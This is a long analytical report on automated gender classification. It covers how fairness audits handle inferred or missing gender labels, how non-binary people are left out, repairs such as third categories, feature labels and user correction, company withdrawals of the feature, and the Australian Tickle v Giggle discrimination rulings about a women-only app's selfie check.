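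Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Fairness Under Unawareness* for audits that infer race or gender. They note that such methods had often overestimated disparities in practice, and explain when to expect an overestimate or an underestimate. Inferred labels therefore do not always shrink the measured disparity, as they do in Lamy and colleagues' formula.

This kind of audit doesn't report results for non-binary people separately, because the classifier labels everyone as a woman or a man. For example, an applicant pool might contain 480 women, 480 men and 40 non-binary people, with selection rates of 40%, 60% and 10%. If the classifier labels all the women and men correctly and splits the non-binary applicants equally between the two labels, the audit will report selection rates of 38.8% for women and 58.0% for men. Those figures would not show that a third group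 had done far worse than either.

Researchers still use inferred gender because it is often the only gender data available on a large scale. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) infers researchers' gender from their names. The paper says that asking people would be the most valid way to record identity but is impractical for a dataset of that size, and that its method does not recover gender identity. The results may still be useful as indicators of women's and men's overall representation, but they contain no information about non-binary researchers.

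Trying to correct unfairness using unreliable group labels can make it worse. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) simulated a population with a 40% minority whose inferred group labels were much less reliable than the majority's. Methods that ignored these errors produced a larger real gap between the groups as the fairness requirement became stricter, while methods that accounted for the errors reduced the gap.

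The researchers set the simulation's difference in false discovery rate (one minus precision) at 30 percentage points, which they justified by comparing it with a 34-point difference in Gender Shades. But Gender Shades had swapped the names of precision and recall, so the 34 points were the difference between groups in the share of people IBM's service misclassified. The simulation shows what could happen with labels this unreliable, but its settings match the Gender Shades results less closely than the researchers thought.

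### When nobody has recorded gender identity

All these formulas require auditors to know which group each person belongs to. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) argues that most work on fairness assumes they know this, but that gender identity and sexual orientation are often missing from the data.

They give several reasons why data on gender identity may be missing or out of date. The people who designed a form may not have thought to ask, or the law may restrict what they can record. Answering can be dangerous where transgender people face discrimination or persecution. Gender identity can also change over time or between social settings, so an old answer may no longer be right. Tomasev and colleagues go further and describe some characteristics as "fundamentally unmeasurable", because putting them into fixed categories may be misguided.

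Tomasev and colleagues describe a model for predicting who would contract HIV, which identified 38.6% of future cases. When its developers checked women and men separately, they found that it had identified 46.4% of the cases among men and none among women. They could discover this only because the records included sex. If the records don't show who is transgender, developers can't detect a similar failure for transgender patients.

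The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit organisation, distinguishes between asking people for demographic information and assigning it by observation or inference. It also warns that such data has long been misused (CDT, 2024). Asking respects people's own descriptions, but only some will answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Inferring that someone is transgender can expose them against their will. Tomasev and colleagues cite software that searches medical notes for transgender patients to assess their care. Such software could identify people who had never told their doctor they were transgender.

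Even a few mistakes in recording who is transgender can make a large accuracy gap look much smaller. Suppose that 1,000 people out of 100,000 are transgender, and that the records are wrong for 1% of both transgender and cisgender people. The records would correctly list 990 people as transgender, but they would also list 990 cisgender people as transgender. By Lamy and colleagues' formula, a 23-point gap in accuracy would then appear as about 11.5 points.

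This makes one method of protecting privacy less suitable for small groups. Lamy and colleagues suggest randomly changing some group labels before releasing the data, so that no single label is certain. If the data holders changed 10% of the labels in this example, about 92% of the people listed as transgender would be cisgender, and the measured gap would shrink from 23 points to about 1.9. Researchers who knew the error rates could correct for this, but the correction would multiply random error by about twelve.

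Other methods try to protect groups without knowing who belongs to them. Tomasev and colleagues describe training methods that reduce the worst error rate any sufficiently large group could have, whoever its members are. The protection again depends on the group's size. If a system's overall error rate is 2.2%, a group that makes up 20% of the population can't have an error rate above about 11%, because at that rate it would account for every mistake. A group that makes up 1% could have an error rate of 100%. These methods can give large groups a useful guarantee, but transgender people may be too few for it to rule out a high error rate.

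*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) instead estimates how many members of each group were, for example, selected or rejected. An audit needs only these totals, so it doesn't have to label each person correctly. But the formulas again compare two groups, and the estimation method has to be trained on data in which group membership is known.

### Comparing similar people

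Individual fairness requires software to treat similar people similarly, without sorting them into groups. This requires a definition of "similar". If it means that two people's faces look alike, software should give a woman and a man who look alike the same label, and so would have to misgender at least one of them. If it means that two people have the same gender identity, auditors need to know people's gender identities, which is the information they were missing. Tomasev and colleagues therefore regard individual fairness as promising but difficult to put into practice.

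Counterfactual fairness is a test of whether a classifier's output would change if one characteristic of a person were different and everything relevant stayed the same. A gender classifier's output should change if the person's gender changes, so the useful comparison would be between a trans man and the same man had he been cisgender. But nobody can say what his face would look like in that case, because hormones, age at transition and many other things could make a difference.

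The method works better for software that should ignore gender. *EQUITRIAGE* changes the patient's gender in a medical case and counts how often the urgency rating changes. It attributes a rate below 5% to random variation and treats one above 15% as evidence of systematic bias.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, covering five racial categories and two gender presentations. The clothes, pose and background stayed the same. When asked to choose between two versions of the same person, vision-language models tended to pick the male version as the higher earner and the female version as safer to approach.

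Editing can make a face look more masculine or more feminine, but it can't produce a non-binary version, because non-binary people have no characteristic appearance. Written tests don't have this limitation, since a text can state someone's gender or pronouns. Shan and colleagues gave models the same sentence with each of 11 sets of pronouns. Their test was lenient, because it counted two responses as different only if their similarity in meaning scored below 0.3, where 1 means that the meanings match.

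### Letting the software give no answer

A gender classifier could also give no label when its confidence is low. Whether this looks like an improvement depends on how auditors count the missing labels.

Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three tools on the names of 11,999 marathon runners whose self-reported gender appeared in the race results. The most accurate tool, NamSor, classified every name. The researchers then tried discarding answers it gave with less than 90% confidence.

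| NamSor's results | All answers | Answers with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of names classified | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Wrong or missing answers, as a share of all names | 4.8% | 21.7% |

The stricter rule removed most of the wrong answers but left about 21% of the names without a gender.

The missing answers probably did not affect everyone equally. Without a minimum confidence level, NamSor was wrong about 12.8% of runners from Asia and 0.4% of those from Europe. If low confidence goes with a high risk of error, as it should, the stricter rule would exclude many more Asian runners. A study of women in sport that used only confident answers could be mainly about Europeans and Americans.

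A two-label system misgenders fewer non-binary people if it declines to classify some of them, but neither the error rate among people classified nor the rate of wrong or missing answers can show this benefit. Suppose that the system classifies 60 out of 100 non-binary people and gives no answer for the other 40. All 60 answers are wrong, so it misgenders 60% of the group, compared with 100% if it had classified everyone. Both error rates are 100% in either case.

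A developer could reduce this figure to zero by never giving an answer, so auditors also need to report how often the system declines. The best record for each group would therefore be the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers. (Sebo and colleagues could not provide one for non-binary runners, because they drew their sample only from the women's and men's results.)

Confidence scores are a poor guide to when a system should decline to classify someone, since a system with only two labels can assign one to a non-binary person with high confidence. A confidence threshold will mostly exclude people whose appearance or name is hard for the software to classify, and many of them will be women or men.

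The harm from leaving someone unclassified also depends on how the software is used. An advertising screen can show something suitable for anyone, but a person who can't get through a door because the software did not classify them is no better off than someone it misgendered.

Recent tests of language and vision-language models differ in whether a missing answer lowers a model's score. Chen, Huang and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their comparisons, mostly because a model had refused to choose. Shan and colleagues counted answers without pronouns against a model, which lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro because almost half of its answers had none. They acknowledge that avoiding pronouns may be a sensible way not to misgender someone, but they wanted to test whether models could use the right ones.

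### Evidence that the formulas leave out

Recall counts every wrong label as one error. In the Instagram audit, Clarifai's service labelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket "male" with a confidence of 0.951. If the service labels a trans woman "male", recall gives that error the same weight, although it may add to years of similar experiences for her.

Scheuerman and colleagues tried to capture such differences by reading the captions. They found that people using the trans hashtags wrote personal stories, stated their gender or criticised the idea that appearance reveals it, while those using #man and #woman seldom wrote much about gender. The captions therefore help explain what a wrong label might mean to some transgender people, but give little basis for comparing their reactions with those of cisgender people.

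Interviews and captions can also include people whom no formula covers, such as those Quaresmini and Zanotti describe who reject any classification of their gender. The formula for recall needs a correct label y for each person, and these people have none. An auditor can leave them out of the calculation or count every label the classifier gives them as wrong, but has to ask them to find out whether they would prefer another label, no label, or not to have their faces analysed at all.

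## Proposed repairs: more categories, other labels, user correction and removal

Balancing the training data by race and gender can reduce errors on darker-skinned women, and letting software decline to classify doubtful cases can reduce wrong labels. But neither change gives non-binary people a correct label or lets anyone choose their own. Researchers have therefore also proposed adding categories, describing something other than gender, letting people correct the result, asking people their gender, or not recording gender at all.

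### A third category

In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), Wu, Protopapas and colleagues trained a classifier with a third label, "non-binary". They collected about 2,000 images of 67 people on Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities. The list described some as genderfluid, genderqueer or agender, but the classifier had one label for them all. A second collection had 12,000 images of 168 women and men, with a more even racial mix than older datasets.

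The researchers first trained a neural network on Adience, the collection in which 86% of people had lighter skin, to label faces "male" or "female". They then kept most of this network fixed and retrained its last part on the new images, with three labels. This technique, called transfer learning, needs far fewer images than training a network from scratch. The researchers built two more networks in similar ways and combined the scores of all three.

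| Accuracy on the new test images | Original two-label network | Combined three-label model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Women | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| Non-binary people | 0% | 92.0% |
| Everyone | 51.7% | 90.4% |

Of the 1,260 test images, 510 showed non-binary people, so no two-label system could have scored above 59.5%. Nearly all of the 39-point improvement came from adding a label that could be correct for those images. The new model classified only about 19 more images of women and men correctly than the old one.

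The 92.0% may also overstate how well the model would do on people who were not in its training data. The dataset had about 30 images of each non-binary person, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether they kept each person's images together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If they split the images at random, almost everyone in the test set would also have appeared in the training set, and the model could have scored well by learning to recognise 67 faces.

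Non-binary people made up 40% of the test images, far more than in an ordinary crowd. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 passers-by are non-binary, and that the model labels 92 of them correctly but also labels 5% of the women and men non-binary. It would label 587 people non-binary, and 495 of them (84%) would be women or men. The 5% is an assumption, but the model did mislabel about 11% of the women and men in the test. A model with a third category can therefore misgender people whom the old system would have classified correctly.

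Wu and colleagues judged fairness by dividing the lowest accuracy for any of the three groups by the highest. The combined model scored 96%, above their threshold of 80%. But they noticed that the model was more likely to misclassify people of colour and LGBTQ people, which this ratio doesn't measure.

### The dispute over a non-binary "look"

In an interview with VentureBeat, Keyes criticised the study for treating non-binary people as a "third gender" between men and women. Non-binary people look and live in many different ways, Keyes said, and don't all want to be treated alike. Keyes also objected to the use of celebrities, who face unusual pressure over their appearance and are less likely to be poor, disabled or people of colour. Keyes compared the approach to trying to fix bias against women by adding only pictures of women with pigtails.

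The criticism of the sample is convincing, because a classifier can learn a third category only from what its training pictures have in common. A non-binary person who looks unlike the 67 public figures may still be labelled male or female. The model had three separate labels, so it did not place non-binary people between women and men. However, Wu and colleagues proposed something close to this for future work, which was to measure gender expression on a scale from femininity to masculinity. Such a scale might describe someone's appearance, but it has no obvious place for an agender person's gender identity.

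Wu and colleagues acknowledge that gender identity is not necessarily tied to appearance, and that some non-binary people look more feminine or masculine in some settings than in others. Two photographs of the same person could therefore receive different labels even though their gender identity had not changed.

Keyes also objects that such projects give surveillance a "veneer of inclusion" and then require more pictures of non-binary people to correct their mistakes. Better data would not answer this objection. Keyes (2018) had already asked how a system with fixed categories could include every non-binary gender. Wu and colleagues' classifier combines them into one category, which they list as a limitation.

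### Offering a model the answer "nonbinary"

A researcher can add a third gender category to a vision-language model's question without retraining the model. In the test from *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* described earlier, InternVL2-8B labeled only 332 of 5,675,715 marked areas containing a generated person as "nonbinary".

This shows that the model rarely used the label, but it isn't an error rate. Calculating recall would require knowing how many people in the images were non-binary, but generated figures have no gender identity and the prompts did not specify one. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the 332 labels were right.

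The count may be low because the image generators produced few figures that viewers would describe as non-binary, or because InternVL2-8B avoided the label. The researchers had checked the model on 229 photographs from *VisoGender* (2023), a test set for gender bias, and it matched the human label for 228 of them. But that set's annotators had described everyone as either masculine or feminine, so the check could not test how well the model used "nonbinary".

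Human annotators rarely choose the label "nonbinary" either. Girrbach and colleagues report that it accounted for less than 1% of the perceived-gender labels in FACET, another image dataset. They consider visual cues generally inadequate for assigning this label, because viewers would have to interpret gender expression, and interpretations vary between cultures. A larger or newer model might use the label more often, but it would still have to guess from the same cues.

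In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues added androgynous faces to their edited photographs of people at work. They produced 36 images each of men, women and androgynous people, changing only the face and not the hair, make-up or accessories. They asked for estimates of each person's salary and education, but not gender. On a scale of six salary brackets, the average estimates for the male and androgynous versions differed by about a quarter of a bracket. The education estimates for the androgynous and female versions were almost the same.

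The pilot suggests that audits can test how models treat people who don't look clearly male or female. It does not test whether software can identify non-binary people, and Chen and colleagues stress that it concerns visual presentation, not gender identity.

### Describing features instead of gender

The researchers who ran the Instagram audit would like companies to stop classifying gender and use labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" instead, according to CU Boulder. Half of the services had labelled the long-haired lead researcher female, whereas "long hair" would have been correct. A service can also combine feature labels, reporting both a beard and make-up without deciding what they imply about gender. The researchers pointed out that a cosmetics advertiser might find a make-up label more useful than a gender label, because the make-up label would include everyone who wears make-up.

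Accurate labels can still be stereotyped, because software labels only some of what is true of a picture. GESIS's *New publication shows gender bias in image recognition systems* summarises a 2020 study of commercial services that used photographs of members of the US Congress and images they had posted on Twitter. The study found that labels could be both correct and biased, and that images of women received three times as many labels about physical appearance as images of men. For example, a service might label a woman at a lectern "smiling" and a man at the same lectern "speaker", and both labels could be true.

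Rondina and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more recent test of photographs of people with and without Down syndrome. Clarifai's service gave women more labels about beauty and men more about education. Gender can also reappear in the name of an object, as in IBM's label "women's shorts" in the Instagram audit.

A customer can also infer gender from features. Park and He found a correlation of −0.79 between "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" in CelebA, so a customer could treat everyone with lipstick as a woman and everyone else as a man. If each attribute appeared in half of the images, this rule would match the "Male" label for about 90% of them ((1 + 0.79)/2). Customers could therefore still classify gender after the service stopped doing so, using an even cruder method.

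Feature labels therefore work best when the customer needs to know about the feature itself. A company would also have to choose features that people can agree are present, which rules out some in CelebA, such as "Pointy Nose".

### Renaming the answer "apparent gender"

A company can also keep the classifier and change its labels. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes an image-labelling project that replaced "female" and "male" with "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine". Annotators could also choose "unknown". The project did not offer "non-binary", on the grounds that nobody can label gender identity from an image.

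The new names refer only to appearance, which other people can check by looking at the picture. They also suit cases where researchers have no contact with the people pictured. *VisoGender* uses "perceived gender presentation" for this reason and warns that its labels may differ from a person's own identity.

Renaming the labels does not remove the stereotypes, though. VisoGender's annotators relied on facial features, hair and "stereotypical clothing", much as anyone guessing a stranger's gender would. If a company renamed its two labels without retraining the software, it would still sort every photograph the same way. A short-haired woman previously labelled "male" would now be labelled "predominantly masculine", which might be less insulting, but an advertising screen that used the label would still show her products for men.

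Adding "unknown" does more than renaming the other two labels, because it lets annotators decline to choose. But software trained on their labels will avoid a forced choice only if its developers keep that option. The 2021 project chose its terms partly so that researchers could compare them with existing labels such as "woman" and "boy". This is useful for studying bias, but it also shows how easily people can go back to the old categories.

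### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct a gender classifier, as they might correct a person who has misgendered them. Their method, which they call Fairness through Feedback, works as follows:

1. The user provides a photograph, and a neural network predicts "man" or "woman".
2. The program displays the prediction. It asks the user to enter "man", "woman" or "non-binary" if the prediction is wrong, or to leave the field blank if it is right.
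3. If the user enters nothing within five seconds, the program keeps the prediction.
4. If the user enters one of the three listed labels, that label replaces the prediction. If the user enters anything else, the program keeps the prediction.

User correction fixes the final result, whatever caused the mistake, for anyone who answers in time with a listed label. It would work equally well for a darker-skinned woman labelled as a man and for a trans man labelled as a woman. However, it doesn't prevent the first mistake, and the network initially labels every non-binary person wrongly because its training data has only two categories.

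The default in step 3 is a serious weakness. Suppose that 100 trans men use the program, that the network labels 70 of them correctly (about the average in the Instagram audit), and that 20 of the other 30 correct their label in time. Then 90 men would end up with the right label, but the program would treat the 10 remaining mistakes as confirmed. If two-thirds of non-binary users also corrected their label in time, 67 out of 100 would have the right label and 33 the wrong one.

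Step 4 has a similar problem. Someone who enters "agender" has clearly rejected the prediction, but the program keeps it. Quaresmini and Zanotti say that developers can easily extend the list, though any list will leave some people out. A simpler solution would be to save no label when the user doesn't answer or gives an unlisted answer.

Quaresmini and Zanotti designed their method for people the software has miscategorised, and explicitly left out those who reject this kind of classification altogether. Someone who leaves the field blank in protest receives the label the network predicted.

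They also consider whether people could cheat. If a car park reserved spaces near the entrance for women, a man could change his label to get one. They propose prohibiting gender classification wherever the result decides who can use a service or receive a benefit, which would also rule out using it for discounted tickets like Berlin's. An online clothes shop could still use it to choose which section to show first, and a trans woman directed to the men's section could correct the label before the page opened.

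### Why predict at all?

Quaresmini and Zanotti raise an objection to their own method: if the user has the final say, the shop could simply ask which section they want. They largely accept the premise, agreeing that their method makes the software slower and less automatic, but they consider this a reasonable trade-off for fairness. They add that the method could help build a more inclusive dataset from the photographs and corrected labels of users who consent.

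This is a good reason to add a question to an existing classifier, but not to keep the classifier once the question is there. The prediction affects the final label only when someone doesn't answer, and in those cases nobody has checked whether it is right. Collecting data to improve the prediction doesn't help much, because users would still need to be able to overrule it. Collecting that data would also bring back the problem of teaching software what non-binary people look like.

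Quaresmini and Zanotti's strongest argument is that companies already use these systems, a complete ban may be hard to achieve, and a correction step is better than none. They do not claim that anyone should use gender classification.

They also suggest a formula for how useful a classifier will be over time:

U(t) ∝ A(t)/L(t)

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that a classifier's usefulness is proportional to its accuracy divided by the incompleteness of its list of labels. If accuracy rose from 80% to 90% while incompleteness grew by a fifth, usefulness would fall by about 6%. The formula expresses the idea that better predictions can't make up for categories that are increasingly out of date. But Quaresmini and Zanotti do not say how to measure incompleteness, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the relationship.

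There is no evidence yet of how people would respond to the correction step. Quaresmini and Zanotti had built only a prototype for internal evaluation and reported no user study. They recognise that it may be unfair to leave correction to the people the software most often misclassifies. The method needs a person with a device and time to answer, so they expect it to be realistic mainly in smartphone apps.

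### Asking people directly

Keyes recommends that researchers use the gender people have already disclosed, or ask them to describe it in their own words. This removes the classifier and its unequal errors. Asking works well when the person is present, knows why someone is asking, and can skip the question or change the answer later. An app that only needs to know how to address someone can ask for a pronoun or title.

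The design of the question still matters. In *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested five forms with 350 binary and non-binary people, presenting the forms as part of a health service, a social media site and a dating app. Most participants found a choice of only "male or female" exclusive and uncomfortable in all three settings. A form with only two options therefore repeats one of the classifier's main faults, even though users report their own gender. An open text field avoids this but makes the answers harder to count.

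An honest answer can also put someone at risk. If a company publishes survey results for a team of twelve with only one non-binary member, colleagues may be able to work out which answers that person gave. In a country that persecutes transgender people, a leaked database could be far more dangerous. The Instagram audit describes a related dilemma in hiring. An employer that records trans women simply as women can't tell whether it discriminates against them in particular, but recording them as trans may reveal something they wanted to keep private and make deliberate discrimination easier.

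Self-report is also impractical for some uses, such as recording the gender of everyone who walks through a station. A shop could instead survey a random sample of customers, and 400 answers would give the percentage of women to within about 5 points. This would be enough for many stocking decisions if the people who declined to answer were similar to those who agreed. But if 1% of customers were non-binary, the sample would include only about four of them.

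People in historical photographs may no longer be alive to state their gender, but letters or biographies can sometimes show how a named person described it. For an unnamed person in a crowd, a researcher can only record how viewers perceive the person's gender, with "unknown" as an option, or leave gender out.

### Leaving gender out

Keyes suggests that designers first ask whether a product needs to involve gender, and then whether gender is the information they really want. A building with gender-neutral toilets doesn't need a camera to control who enters them. Advertisers can use people's interests or past purchases to predict what they will buy, as many already do. Keyes acknowledges that this does not entirely remove gendered assumptions from advertising.

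The Berlin ticket campaign also shows how little a classifier may add, since ordinary machines sold the same discounted ticket without one.

Some companies have withdrawn gender classification, so their services can no longer misgender people in this way. But a company with no gender data cannot check whether it treats women, men and non-binary people equally. It can partly solve this by asking volunteers for their gender in a separate audit and keeping the answers out of the product.

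The table compares these repairs by their effect on four faults of a standard two-label classifier.

| Repair | Unequal error rates | No correct label for non-binary people | Gender inferred from appearance | Gender assigned without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third category | Remain | Partly fixed, mainly for people who resemble the training examples | Remains | Remains |
| Feature labels | May affect the new labels | Fixed if no label implies a gender | Fixed unless customers infer gender themselves | Fixed on the same condition |
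| "Apparent gender" | Remain | Partly fixed if "unknown" is an option | Remains, but openly | Remains, as a perceived gender |
| User correction | Fixed for people who answer in time | Fixed for people whose gender is listed | Remains in the first prediction | Partly fixed, since the question comes after the prediction |
| Self-report | Fixed | Fixed if people can use their own words | Fixed | Fixed |
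| No gender data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

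## What companies, courts and lawmakers have done

Google, IBM and Microsoft withdrew gender classification from their image-analysis software between 2020 and 2022, for different reasons. Amazon still offers it but advises customers against some uses.

### Withdrawals by Google, IBM and Microsoft

In February 2020, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would stop labelling people in pictures "man" or "woman" and use neutral labels such as "person" instead. Google said that software cannot infer a person's gender from appearance and that the labels conflicted with its published principle of avoiding unfair bias. The first reason would apply even to software that made very few mistakes.

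In June 2020, shortly after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna told members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose software for recognising or analysing faces. In his letter, Krishna objected to mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of basic rights. The withdrawal had little to do with gender, but it included IBM's gender classifier along with the rest of its face analysis software.

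Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred emotion, gender and age. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. The company said predicting these attributes could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It retired the gender feature even though its classifier had been the most accurate of the five in the August 2018 retest.

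Microsoft also retired its labels for hair, facial hair and make-up, the kind of description that Scheuerman and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to gender. It made an exception for some accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app, which describes people and surroundings to blind users.

These withdrawals made gender labels less convenient to obtain, but developers can still get them elsewhere. DeepFace and InsightFace are free to download, and a vision-language model will often guess a person's gender if a user asks.

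### What Amazon still offers

Amazon still offers gender classification in late 2026. Its Rekognition service does not return a gender by default, but developers can request it. A developer who requests all attributes, perhaps to detect glasses and smiles, also receives a gender label for every face the software analyses.

AWS only recommends against using its gender labels to determine gender identity or to make decisions about people's rights, privacy or access to services. It is stricter about emotion labels, which customers "may not" use in ways that violate the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act or other applicable law. The gender entry has no such sentence, although customers must obey the law in either case.

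In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for face recognition, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. The suspension did not remove Rekognition's gender labels.

### Giggle's selfie check

Kairos, a smaller company included in the 2018 retest, supplied the gender classification software for Giggle, an Australian social app for women. A court case about the app produced an unusually detailed account of how a business used such software.

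The app's founder, Sall Grover, had the idea after therapy for trauma from sexual abuse, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024). She wanted to give women an online refuge from harassment, stalking and unwanted sexual pictures. They could use it to find flatmates and work, get advice from one another or, in one part of the app, look for a lesbian partner.

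Giggle released a test version in February 2020, before it had an automated check. Soon afterwards, it received more than 5,000 applications from people whom Grover judged to be male from their selfies. She said that similar waves followed about every three weeks. (The court could not tell whether she was including transgender women.)

Grover's father found Kairos, which advertised "gender detection". Grover took this to mean the detection of biological sex, and considered it "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day". The check worked as follows:

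1. An applicant entered a phone number and took a selfie.
2. Kairos's software classified the face. If it labelled the applicant female, she got access immediately. Otherwise, a message told her to try again, and Giggle received no notification.
3. Grover, her mother or a friend later looked through the selfies of people the software had admitted, and blocked anyone who looked male to them. The judge found that Grover had probably done nearly all of this work.

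Grover testified that she chose a setting of 94% accuracy. She said this made the software less likely to reject a woman because of a poor photograph, while still rejecting most men. The judge accepted that Giggle had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would admit people in doubtful cases.

A customer can't choose an accuracy rate, because accuracy depends on whose faces the software classifies. The 94% may have been a confidence level, or the accuracy Kairos reported for a particular threshold. Either way, Giggle's priorities were the opposite of those in NIST's locker-room test, which kept men out even though that meant stopping more women.

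A lenient setting can admit many men when most applicants are men. Suppose 5,000 men and 100 women apply, and the software labels 94% of each group correctly. It would admit 300 men and 94 women, so about three quarters of the new users would be men. This helps explain why Grover wanted a second check.

Grover also could not have learned from the 94% figure how many darker-skinned women the software would refuse. Kairos's classifier mislabelled 22.5% of the darker-skinned women in the 2018 retest, but Giggle may have used a different version, and its lenient setting probably let more women through.

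The human check could not correct such refusals, because it covered only people the software had admitted. A woman the software refused could email Giggle. In her written evidence, Grover said the team would then look at the photograph, admit the applicant if she appeared female and ask for another picture if they were unsure. But in cross-examination she said one address sometimes received hundreds or thousands of emails, mostly abuse from men, and that the team routinely deleted them or left them unread.

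### How Giggle removed Roxanne Tickle

Roxanne Tickle is a transgender woman whose Queensland birth certificate has recorded her sex as female since September 2020. She registered with Giggle in February 2021, and the software admitted her. Grover saw Tickle's photograph around September, probably while working through a backlog of selfies, thought she was a man and blocked her.

Grover could not remember doing this, but she testified that she "would have seen the photo and just gone, Male, and blocked", according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026).

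In October Tickle emailed to ask why she could no longer use parts of the app. Grover apologised, asked for her phone number and promised to look into the problem personally. But when Tickle called and texted, Grover looked up the number, saw the selfie and blocked her calls. Grover said she had felt frightened and harassed by a man contacting her on her private number. She also claimed not to know how Tickle had got the number, but the judge in the 2024 case called this "at best disingenuous" because Grover's own email had included it.

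Grover at first wanted Giggle to admit trans women who had "transitioned", which the judge understood to mean that they had had surgery. Tickle had surgery in 2019, so she apparently would have qualified. From about June 2020, however, Giggle's position was that no trans women should have access.

### Two findings of discrimination

Tickle sued Giggle and Grover under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, which prohibits discrimination based on gender identity in the provision of services. Discrimination can be direct, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, or indirect, which means imposing a condition that seems neutral but disadvantages people with that characteristic.

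A single judge decided the case in August 2024. Both sides appealed, and three judges sitting as the Full Court gave their decision on 15 May 2026.

| | Single judge, 2024 | Full Court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Tickle from the app | Indirect discrimination | Direct discrimination |
| Refusing to readmit her | Discrimination not proved | Direct discrimination |
| Damages, in Australian dollars | $10,000 | $20,000 |

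In 2024, the judge rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender. But he found indirect discrimination, because requiring users to look like cisgender women in their photographs disadvantaged trans women.

The Full Court held that Tickle did not have to prove what Grover knew. The Act's definition of gender identity includes a person's "gender-related identity, appearance or mannerisms", and Grover had removed Tickle because of how she looked. The court reasoned that people often discriminate based on appearance without knowing someone's gender identity, and that nobody should have to disclose it to get legal protection. Requiring knowledge would also help anyone who denied that trans women were women, since they could always say they had seen only a man.

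Grover's lawyers argued that she had excluded Tickle because of Tickle's perceived sex, without regard to her gender identity. On this view, the proper comparison was with a cisgender man, whom Grover would also have excluded, so Grover had treated Tickle no worse than anyone else who looked male.

The court compared Tickle with a cisgender woman instead. It drew on an earlier case about a woman with a severe hearing impairment, who said police had treated her complaints less favourably because she could not communicate by conventional speech. Comparing her with a hearing person who had similar difficulty communicating would have made the protection useless. Similarly, comparing Tickle with a man would have treated her as one from the start.

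### The case for a women-only service

Grover's lawyers also argued that the app was a "special measure". The Act allows measures to achieve real equality between men and women, even if this means treating the two differently. The lawyers argued that a service with this purpose could exclude trans women as well as cisgender men.

The Full Court acknowledged that the Act's literal wording could support this reading. But it decided that a measure to promote equality between men and women is a defence only against a claim of sex discrimination, and Tickle's claim concerned gender identity. Otherwise, a landlord could reserve flats for women to improve their access to housing and then refuse women who were breastfeeding, or a women's swimming class could exclude lesbians.

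The court did not decide whether Giggle promoted equality between men and women, because even if Giggle did, this would not have defeated Tickle's claim. It also left open the exact meaning of "sex" in the Act. The judgment therefore doesn't rule out women-only services. It also doesn't settle whether they must all admit trans women, because the Act has exemptions that Grover's lawyers did not rely on, including one for services that by their nature can be provided only to one sex. An organisation can also apply for an exemption.

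In 2024, the judge accepted that Grover genuinely believed a person's sex at birth determines whether they are a man or a woman, and that she had not acted out of malice when she denied that Tickle was a woman. The Full Court nevertheless awarded $8,000 of the $20,000 as aggravated damages. It stressed that its task was to interpret the Act, not to decide whether the law was desirable.

Grover then asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, to clarify women's rights to single-sex spaces, according to IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* (2026). The High Court blocked a further appeal in September, according to Maskell's *Female-only app Giggle For Girls loses appeal in trans discrimination case* (2026) and The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case*, so the Full Court's judgment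 stands.

### What the case decides about the software

The courts did not find that Kairos's software discriminated against Tickle or that using it was unlawful. The software had let her in, and Kairos was not a party to the case.

The courts also did not decide whether a face can reveal a person's sex. Grover's lawyers had asked a biologist whether science could explain why Grover saw a man in Tickle's selfie. The judge in the 2024 case read the biologist's report but found it unhelpful, because the legal meaning of "woman" was not limited to biology and the claim concerned gender identity.

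The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter* argues that a person who checks a system's decisions can introduce "the very discrimination the system was meant to prevent". The case does show that human review does not guarantee fairness. But Giggle installed the software to keep men out, not to prevent discrimination, and Grover was applying her company's policy when she blocked Tickle. A different reviewer with the same instructions might have done the same.

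The software admitted Tickle, but this is also weak evidence that it classified trans women well, because Giggle had set it to favour admission. The court's findings about the software do not include a score for her selfie, so it might have rejected her at a stricter setting.

If the software had rejected Tickle, the Full Court's reasoning would probably still have applied. Giggle would have excluded her because of her gender-related appearance, under a policy against admitting trans women, and could not have defended itself by saying that the software had no information that she was transgender.

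The Full Court's finding relied partly on Giggle's deliberate policy, so a company that welcomed trans women but used an inaccurate classifier might instead face a claim of indirect discrimination. It could defeat that claim by proving that its condition was reasonable. Grover's lawyers did not properly raise this defence at the trial, and the Full Court refused to consider it on appeal. The case therefore gives no guidance on what error rate would be acceptable, or on whether a company should offer people another way to prove they are eligible.

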